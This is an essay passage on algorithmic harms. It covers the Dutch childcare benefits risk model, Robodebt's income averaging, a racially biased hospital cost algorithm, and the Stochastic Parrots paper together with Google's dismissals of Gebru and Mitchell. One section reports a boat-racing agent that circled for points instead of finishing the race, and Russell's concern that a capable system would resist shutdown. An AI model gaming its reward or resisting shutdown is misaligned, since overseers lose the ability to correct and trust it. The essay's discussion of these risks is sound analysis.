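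More broadly, she argued that such systems form a "digital poorhouse". Nineteenth-century poorhouses made relief so unpleasant that only the desperate asked for it, and she thought software did the same more cheaply and out of sight. Three American cases could not prove a general pattern, but the Dutch and Australian scandals soon provided much larger examples.

### How the Dutch tax authority selected families

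The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, from a third for high earners to 96 per cent for some low earners. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so some families have to return money. From 2011 the government, fearing fraud, enforced the rules more and more harshly. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, added a "risk classification model".

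Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains how the Dutch tax authority's risk model worked, relying mainly on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority. The developers compared past applications that the tax authority had classed as correct with those it had classed as incorrect. The model used several dozen risk factors, and an application's risk score was the total of the points it earned for each factor it met. The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent those with the highest scores to an official and suspended the family's payments in the meantime. The official had no information about why the score was high.

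One factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The government told Amnesty International that this did not count as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty replied that scoring people on whether they are Dutch is scoring them on nationality, even if the model treats all other nationalities alike. That reply seems right. The cabinet had already admitted that the authority was more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality.

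Officials also singled out nationalities without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Civil servants referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". Removing the citizenship question from the model would not have changed these practices.

### From small errors to large debts

A high score led to a request for more evidence, but parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. The authority could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature on a childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's own share.

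This rule cost poor families the most, even if officials applied it equally to everyone. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year. A low-income parent receives €9,600 and pays €400, while a high-income parent receives about €3,330 and pays the rest. If both are late paying part of their share, the low-income parent has to repay nearly three times as much.

Officials could then label the parent a fraudster. If such a parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking whether it was true. These parents could not repay in instalments, so the people with the largest debts had to repay the whole sum at once. Some lost their homes, and some marriages broke up under the strain.

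The authority also had to show that the money it recovered covered the cost of its new fraud detection methods. Amnesty International calls this a "perverse incentive", because wrongly recovered money counted towards that requirement as much as any other.

Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families. The scandal became public in 2018. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

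It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. The false accusations go back to 2005, eight years before the authority adopted the model, and Amnesty International itself calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal. The repayment rules would have ruined families no matter how officials had selected them. But the model kept flagging families for investigation, and its secrecy made the accusations harder to answer.

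### Counting and compensating the victims

The government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. It expected several thousand victims, but more than 69,000 people applied, and officials had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a document from the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 44,000 people received compensation, which comes to more than €1.3 billion at the promised minimum.

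The first, quick assessments rejected 14,805 people whom officials later accepted, according to government answers published in 2026 by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. But the government may also have accepted too many. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 accepted parents were not victims. These parents qualified because the authority had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. Its records showed that many had received such letters, but ministers blocked the use of those records because they feared treating citizens unfairly again.

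The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report and said it could not give a number without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated were victims. This is close to a common estimate that the authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents. Neither figure includes their children.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for losses beyond the flat payment. The government wants to make all of them an offer by the end of 2027. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reported that the foundation handling most of these claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to settle at least 675. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one victim. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), who are members of parliament, raised the ruling with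 the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The scandal did not end the practice elsewhere. Agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia have continued to use fraud detection systems that appear to flag some groups disproportionately, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*

### Robodebt's formula

Australia's system compared records rather than making predictions. The welfare agency demanded money from people on benefits if the earnings they had reported to it seemed to disagree with what their employers had told the tax office.

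Australian unemployment benefit depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office usually had only a total for a longer period, often a year. When the agency lacked fortnightly figures, Robodebt divided the total evenly:

assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

This is correct for someone who earns the same amount all year. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other half. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full A$550.

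Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year without showing when the job ended. The formula spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned A$1,000 in each. On that income her benefit would fall by 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$450, leaving A$100. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming and sends her a demand for A$5,850, even though she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

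This error was especially likely to affect casual and seasonal workers, who are also likely to need benefits between jobs. The agency had used tax data before to find cases to check, but officials normally then sought payslips or contacted the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves. Anyone who missed the letter, or could not find payslips from several years earlier, got a debt based on the average. The agency went from about 20,000 such reviews a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

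### The totals and the Royal Commission

The scheme began with a pilot in 2015 and expanded in 2016. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

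A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law, but the proposal to cabinet said no new legislation was necessary. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, a finding he rejects.

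The commission also heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but the department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal did not publish these rulings, so other recipients never learned of them. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

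### Whether to blame the software

Robodebt is an awkward example for critics of AI. The calculation was simple enough to do by hand, and officials had sometimes used averaging before the scheme existed. Ministers and civil servants chose an unlawful method, ignored legal advice and kept going when tribunals ruled against them. On this view, the scandal shows the need for honest officials and better legal oversight, and offers few lessons about AI.

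Many critics reply that an automated system includes the institution that runs it. Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues made the general case in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), which warns against judging an algorithm apart from the people and organisations that act on its output. Dividing annual income by 26 causes harm only when an agency treats the answer as a debt and makes the recipient disprove it. A more sophisticated program would not have helped if the agency had treated its estimates the same way.

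The reply is persuasive about where to look for the harm, but if every institution that uses a computer is part of an AI system, then any cruel policy becomes an AI harm, and the label no longer helps identify what to fix. A more useful test is to ask what would have happened without the automation. In Australia the unlawful method would probably still have produced some false debts, but the agency could not have sent demands to hundreds of thousands of people if each case had needed an official's time. The error came from the decision to use averages as proof, and automation accounts for much of its scale. The Royal Commission addressed both, recommending that officials obtain and disclose proper legal advice and that agencies publish the rules inside automated systems so that independent experts could examine them.

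Eubanks's argument fits this division of blame. She was concerned that computers let an agency act on its existing suspicion of the poor faster and with less contact with the people affected, who then have nobody to explain themselves to.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The American case concerns software that hospitals and insurers use to decide which patients with complex illnesses need extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places in these programs are limited because they are expensive. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million Americans a year. The case involved no hostility to patients and, as far as anyone has shown, broke no law.

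Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms for managing patients' health. Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial algorithm, but the researchers had its inputs, its scores and the outcome it was trained to predict, along with medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for its care programme, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

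At the score needed for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse diabetes, anaemia and kidney disease.

The algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. It did not use race. Sicker people do generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Because the algorithm measured illness by spending, it rated patients who received less care as healthier.

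The score was almost fair as a prediction of cost. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, care later cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per white patient. A company could have defended the product with these figures, as Northpointe defended COMPAS by pointing to its equal predictive values. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health.

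They then estimated the effect of the bias with a simulation, replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

That figure overstates what a new algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used each patient's actual health, which is not known in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the algorithm predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions algorithm was only slightly worse at finding expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the cost predictor.

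Doctors made little difference to the share of Black patients in the program. They made up 19.2 per cent of those the hospital finally enrolled, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The Dutch officials who reviewed high-risk applications also provided little protection, though they had far less information than the doctors.

The manufacturer responded better than either government. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers to test a new prediction target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. It did not need to redesign the algorithm or collect new kinds of data.

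### A mistaken objective

In engineering, a program's objective is what it is trained to predict or achieve. The hospital algorithm had the wrong objective, which was to predict cost. Because it predicted cost well, it underestimated how ill Black patients were, and improving those predictions would not have removed the bias.

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long feared the same fault in more capable systems. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. In a well-known small example from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race.

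Alignment researchers share this problem with researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies the harms AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination and surveillance. Obermeyer and colleagues provide a measured case from a system that affected real patients, which alignment researchers often lack. They also show that a mistaken objective can look sensible, since cost was easy to measure, closely related to illness and standard across the industry.

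The comparison has limits. The hospital algorithm only made predictions and could not act to make them come true. A system that plans and acts might meet a cost target in ways its designers never imagined, such as by discouraging sick people from seeing a doctor. Russell worries more that a capable system would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its objective afterwards. The hospital algorithm had no such tendency, and its maker could simply change the target. The case is also irrelevant to another fear among alignment researchers, that a system may learn a goal different from the one its designers correctly specified.

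The fault was also easier to detect than such faults might be in future. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they could compare the scores with blood tests and diagnoses. If people cannot check an AI system's work, they may have nothing better than the mistaken measure to judge it by. The damage was serious but of a kind that society could survive and correct, unless one believes that many such harms can slowly add up to a catastrophe.

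AI ethics researchers would question the word "mistaken", because the institutions in these cases often got what they had asked for. The care programs existed partly to save money, so predicting cost suited the hospitals and insurers that paid for them. The Dutch tax authority wanted to recover enough money to cover its expenses. The manufacturer did change its target once it saw the evidence, which suggests that its choice was a mistake. But Australian officials kept using their method for years after being told it was unlawful. Alignment usually means matching a system to what its designers or users intend, and a system that better matched those officials' intentions would not have protected anyone.

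## The "Stochastic Parrots" paper and the dismissals at Google

Large language models, which today's chatbots run on, are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. In March 2021, twenty months before ChatGPT, a group led by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who had joined Google after Gender Shades, warned against making these models ever larger. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that the models used too much energy and cost too much money, learned from text that nobody had checked, and produced fluent sentences that people would mistake for the words of someone who meant them. By the time it was published, Gebru and her co-author Margaret Mitchell had lost their jobs at Google, though the company says that Gebru resigned.

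COMPAS, the face programs and the hospital algorithm each did one task, so critics could check their output against arrests, portraits or blood tests. A language model has no single task to check in this way. Bender and colleagues did no experiments and argued mostly from how developers build the models, so several of their claims were forecasts.

### Energy and money

Google's language model BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its Switch-C model, which appeared in early 2021, had 1.57 trillion. Bender and colleagues wanted researchers to weigh the emissions and expense of larger models before starting a project. They cited an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. Strubell's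 team also estimated that such a search cost about $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

The paper's larger concern was how the harms and benefits of language models were distributed. Because climate change harms poor communities first, Bender and colleagues asked whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the environmental effects of English language models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High financial costs would also shut most researchers out of the field.

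The figure of 284 tonnes was far too high. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, calculated that Google's search had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient equipment and had not known that Google ran the search on a smaller model. One of Patterson's co-authors was Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, who had criticised the section on energy in the Stochastic Parrots paper. But the team also calculated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the mistaken figure for Google's search.

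Bender and colleagues also noted that running a widely used model might eventually use far more energy than training it. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text request to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours. But data centres of all kinds together used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026), or roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects this consumption to double by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase.

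Dean was right that models were becoming more efficient, but total consumption still grew, as "Stochastic Parrots" had argued it would. The paper's original argument about fairness holds up less well. Data centres cause a small share of global emissions, and AI only part of that, so language models can account for very little of the flooding in Sudan. Chatbots now also work in many more languages, though usually less well in those with little text online.

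### Training data that nobody had read

GPT-3 learned from about 570 gigabytes of text, most of it from the web, but Bender and colleagues describe how each step of collecting it narrowed the range of views it represented. Young people and people in rich countries are online more. To train GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, OpenAI collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that at most 15 per cent were women or girls. Blogs where older people discuss age discrimination attract few links, so a program that follows links is likely to miss them.

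Filtering narrowed the range further. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept web pages that resembled those Reddit users had linked to. Another collection, used to train Switch-C, left out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. That removes pornography and some hate speech, but also pages where gay and transgender people write about themselves. The remaining text overrepresents what the paper calls hegemonic views, those of people who hold power in a society.

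Bender and colleagues feared that models would then fix these views in place, a problem they called "value-lock". The Black Lives Matter movement changed how Wikipedia covered police shootings, for example, but a model trained on older text would keep the older framing until someone paid to retrain it. They also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when developers gather a dataset without recording what is in it and it becomes too large to document afterwards. They recommended collecting only as much text as developers had the budget to document.

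An audit of image collections had already shown what documentation could uncover. In *Large image datasets*, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) examined ImageNet, a set of 14 million labelled photos that did much to start the boom in image recognition. Its creator, Fei-Fei Li, had been Gebru's doctoral adviser. Prabhu and Birhane found photos taken up women's skirts or secretly on beaches. With a commercial search tool, they could easily identify people in them, including teachers and medical professionals. Many image collections relied on Creative Commons licences, which cover copyright but do not show that the people pictured consented.

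The labels were another problem. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words that includes insults, and its own team had concluded that only 158 of its 2,832 categories for people should stay. Prabhu and Birhane found that 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used racist and misogynistic slurs as labels. Nobody had audited the collection before, and it is a clear example of documentation debt. Its curators withdrew it after the press reported the findings. In a statement quoted in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020), they explained that the collection was too large, and its 32-by-32-pixel images too small, for people to recognise the content easily.

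Developers of language models have mostly become less open about their training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave no details of the training data, citing competition and safety. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, which is much less than Bender and colleagues asked for.

Language models still show bias, but it is often less overt than it was in 2021. GPT-3 could produce abuse in reply to a harmless prompt, and developers now train chatbots further with human feedback to avoid this. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight such models with an adapted version of a psychological test that asks people to pair words quickly. The models did well on standard bias tests, but they still linked Black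 people with weapons and men with science. When asked to choose between candidates, GPT-4 tended to suggest people with white-sounding names for supervisor jobs and others for clerical ones. The eight models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may differ, and a word association is weaker evidence of harm than a rejected job application. Still, the results support the 2021 paper's warning that automated tests can miss subtler bias.

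The claim about dominant views needs more revision. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to opinion polls with those of Americans. Further training with human feedback moved the models' answers towards those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. These people are influential, but their views are far from the white supremacist ones that Bender and colleagues expected web text to amplify. The opinions a chatbot repeats depend heavily on what its developer does after training the model on web text.

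### The octopus

The name "stochastic parrot" rests on an argument about meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probability, and Bender and colleagues described a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to what they mean. Bender and Koller had made the argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where they held that a system that learns from form alone cannot, even in principle, learn meaning. Form is the marks on a page or the sounds of speech. Meaning, as they use the word, is the relation between those forms and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate.

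They illustrate this with a story, which Weil (2023) retells in *You Are Not a Parrot*. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. It then cuts B off and answers in B's place. The octopus handles small talk well. Then A writes that a bear is attacking, that she has some sticks, and that she needs advice. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help. Given a similar message about a bear and a stick, GPT-2 produced the reply, "You're not going to get away with this!"

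A reader who does not already know a language cannot work out its meaning from marks on a page alone. People learn to connect words with things because they share a world with other speakers and attend to the same objects. The octopus receives only the marks, so it cannot learn this connection, however clever it is. A language model trained only on text is in the same position.

As *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, Bender and Koller meant the story as an illustration, not a test. In their view, an octopus that happened to give good advice would still lack meaning. A clever chatbot therefore cannot refute the argument, but a chatbot's failures cannot prove it either.

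The central disagreement is over what counts as meaning. Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford who also invests in AI companies, told Weil that tying meaning to things in the world is a "narrow position". He argues that a word's meaning lies in the contexts in which it appears, and a model trained on billions of words has many such contexts to draw on. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) similarly objects that linguists judge the models by requirements that come from their own theories. Experiments can't settle this, because the two sides could accept all the same measurements and still disagree about what the word "meaning" covers.

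One claim in the 2021 paper is easier to test. Bender and colleagues wrote that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found a record of the board's current state in the model's internal activity. When they altered that record, the model changed its predictions to moves that would be legal on the altered board. A 64-square board is far simpler than the real world, but the result shows that training on sequences alone can produce an internal model of the situation they describe.

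*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tests the parrot claim on ordinary language models, using tasks resembling invented languages in which following an instruction's meaning conflicts with familiar word patterns. A system that only repeated common patterns should ignore the instruction. Across three families of rules, the models moved in the direction that the meaning predicted, and for every rule at least one model clearly followed it. This held even for base models, which are trained only to predict text. Familiar patterns still strongly influenced the models, and the experimenters do not claim that the models understand as people do. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a related difficulty, that models can learn a new task from a handful of examples, which simple pattern matching does not easily explain.

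These findings are evidence against the paper's description of language models as "haphazardly stitching" text together. A critic could accept them, including the Othello result, and still make the narrower claim that a text generator has no intention to communicate.

### Understanding and ability

"Stochastic Parrots" asserted that language models do not understand language, not that they would fail at tasks, though people often quote it as a prediction that they would never be able to do much. Bender and colleagues acknowledged that the models were beating records on tests designed to measure understanding. They argued that the scores were misleading, and had evidence from Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, who had studied a test of reasoning on which BERT scored 77 per cent, close to the score of untrained people. BERT had relied on accidental clues, such as the word "not" appearing more often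 in correct answers. When Niven and Kao removed the clues, it did no better than chance.

Bender and colleagues concluded from this that research effort was misdirected, because raising test scores with bigger models took time away from developing methods that capture meaning or work with small, well-documented datasets. They doubted that higher scores brought anyone closer to systems that understand language in general, and asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path".

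*To Dissect an Octopus* quotes Bender and Koller's earlier, more specific claim that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". GPT-3, which also learned only from text, soon answered their arithmetic questions correctly when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried them. GPT-2 may have failed partly because it was trained to predict what a web page would say next, not to give right answers, and web pages contain plenty of wrong sums.

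By 2026 the models could do far more than simple arithmetic. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. An accidental clue in a test can't explain this result, because nobody had the answer beforehand.

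One could still say that the models do not understand the proof. Lean itself checks only form. It verifies that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which requires no understanding of what a wave is. "Stochastic Parrots" said in 2021 that language models can do tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form", and mathematics may therefore be one of them. But if the phrase covers a proof that eluded mathematicians for 35 years, it excludes much less than the paper implied, and it gives little guidance about what the next model will be unable to do.

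Bender and Koller could also reply that their argument was about models trained on text alone. Current models also learn from images and from feedback on whether their answers are right. That reply is fair, but an argument that does not cover current models cannot show that they are parrots. The claim that larger models were a diversion has held up worst of any in the paper, at least if the aim was to build capable systems. It remains unclear whether they were a diversion from finding out how language works.

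Models that prove theorems can still get an easy question wrong. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even a very capable system may fail at things people find obvious, so such mistakes do not settle how capable a model is. It also argues that excellent performance on one kind of task does not establish broad ability.

The distinction between understanding and capability also matters to a wider dispute, over whether AI could one day cause human extinction. "Stochastic Parrots" does not support the conclusion that language models could never be dangerous on a large scale, though someone who hears them called parrots may draw it. A model might be able to write malicious software or plan an attack without understanding what it is doing in Bender's sense. Likewise, showing that a model can prove theorems does not show that it would try to escape human control.

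### Text that nobody stands behind

The warnings about fluent text do not depend on whether language models understand language. When people read a sentence in a language they know, they automatically imagine someone who meant it. Bender and colleagues argued that this habit becomes a weakness when a machine produces the text, because no person or organisation has to take responsibility for whether it is true.

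"Stochastic Parrots" cites a machine translation error from 2017, when a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook and the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him. Bender and colleagues thought readers were less likely to notice such a mistake the longer and smoother the translation was. As in the face recognition cases, the police acted on a confident output without checking it.

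"Stochastic Parrots" also predicted that people would use language models to write students' essays, fill extremist message boards with imaginary supporters, and spread prejudice that later models would learn. Some of this has plainly happened. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a detection program on 65,000 English-language web articles and estimated that AI had written about half of the new ones since late 2024. Detectors make errors, so the true share is uncertain. Graphite also found that people had written most of the articles in Google's search results, which suggests that many of the AI-written ones have few readers.

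The evidence for the worry about later models is mixed. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on the output of earlier ones and found that rare content disappeared first. That loss would affect minority voices most, as Bender and colleagues feared. However, the experiments largely replaced human text with model output, whereas many developers now use synthetic text on purpose, and they usually select it carefully and mix it with human text.

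### How Gebru and Mitchell left Google

Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to lead its Ethical AI team with Mitchell. The team persuaded the company to limit its face recognition service to public figures and to stop an email feature from assuming that engineers were men. Both women also complained repeatedly about how Google treated women and Black employees. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that some colleagues admired Gebru's frankness and others avoided her for fear of an argument.

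In September 2020 about 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, and nobody from the Ethical AI team was invited. The same month Gebru wrote to Bender, and they began the paper with the graduate student Angelina McMillan-Major and four of Gebru's colleagues. Dean wrote to Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it". The paper passed internal review, and the group submitted it to a conference.

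On 19 November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names within about a week. Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, had a document listing the paper's faults but was allowed only to read it aloud to her. By Gebru's account, its criticisms were that the paper was too gloomy and that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply. Kacholia responded by asking her to confirm that she had complied.

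On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open review process. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team had had time to adjust. She sent the other to a mailing list for women at Google's AI lab. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints it in full. In it, Gebru accused managers of silencing marginalised people and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because there was "zero accountability". The next day Kacholia rejected the conditions and ended Gebru's employment at once, citing the second email as conduct unfit for a manager.

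Google says that Gebru resigned. Dean told staff that she had made demands, including the names of everyone consulted about the paper, and had said she would leave if Google refused. He also said that her group had given reviewers one day's notice when the rules required two weeks, and that the paper ignored newer work on efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru said that Google had fired her. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported in December that she said she had asked to negotiate. She later told MIT Technology Review that the paper cited 128 works, and that her group had sought comments from people who build language models and people likely to disagree.

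Both sides describe the same emails. Gebru said she would go if Google refused her conditions, but she proposed to leave later. Google chose to make her leave that day, for a reason unrelated to her offer, and the word "resigned" leaves out that choice. Dean's criticism of the paper had some merit, as the 284-tonne figure shows, but authors normally deal with missing citations by adding them. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and one academic who read the submission called it "middle of the road". Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop it, or why. Some employees thought Google was protecting a technology important to its search business, and others suspected rivalry with teams closer to its products.

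By mid-December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". In February 2021 Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure, and Google said it would judge executives partly on diversity goals, as NDTV reported. Google did not withdraw its account of what had happened.

Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. According to Simonite's sources at Google, she had written a program to search her work email for notes about incidents she considered discriminatory, to support Gebru. In a statement included in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), Google accused her of removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender. In Bloomberg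 News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she says that she and her team were "being increasingly punished" for the trauma of Gebru's firing. Both accounts could be true, because she could have broken the rules on data while collecting evidence of discrimination. Outsiders have not seen the files, so they cannot tell how serious the breach was.

The published paper lists only four authors, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", the name Mitchell used after Google told its employees to remove theirs. In her talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) also credits Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson.

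### A similar dispute at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers who worked on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems, above all very capable ones, from causing serious harm. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), reported that the company accused Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni of a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. They dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the complaint was about how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

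Mitchell's case is the closer parallel because both companies cited the handling of confidential information, and the employees in both cases believed they were being punished for raising concerns. Gebru's case differs because the disputed paper became public, so anyone can judge whether it deserved suppression, while the messages to METR remain private.

The researchers at Google and OpenAI worried about different harms, but they depended on their employers in the same way. Safety researchers therefore have the same reasons as ethics researchers to want the protections Gebru asked for in her 2020 interview. These were legal protection for whistleblowers, more research without company money, and outside oversight of technology firms. She warned that without them, ethics researchers inside a company could become a "fig leaf".

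### Where the authors stand now

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021 to do such research outside the large companies. She published *Deep Unlearning* in 2026 and gave interviews that autumn as the debate about slowing AI grew. Her priorities are long-standing. In an earlier piece quoted by Simonite, she wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world", and said she worried more about groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers. In 2023 she, Bender, McMillan-Major and Mitchell jointly criticised an open letter that cited their paper in calling for a pause.

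Mitchell now works at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. She and three colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025) that the risks to people grow as a system acts with less human control. Many safety researchers would agree, though they might have different risks in mind.

Bender has become more opposed to the technology. The 2021 paper discussed how to keep the benefits of large models, such as better captions for deaf people, while limiting the harm. In *The AI Con* (2025), she and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term that lumps unrelated programs together. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”* (2026), Bender and Muldowney call it "untenable" to acknowledge the harms of these systems while leaving room for responsible use. They recommend judging each tool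 separately, so that the usefulness of software that turns scanned pages into text, for example, does not count as a defence of chatbots.

They anticipate the reply that AI has produced real scientific results, and call it "wishcasting". They argue that people who make this reply usually rely on hyped reporting that obscures which technology did what. That complaint is often fair, but it doesn't apply to the local smoothing proof, which anyone with Lean can check without relying on news reports.

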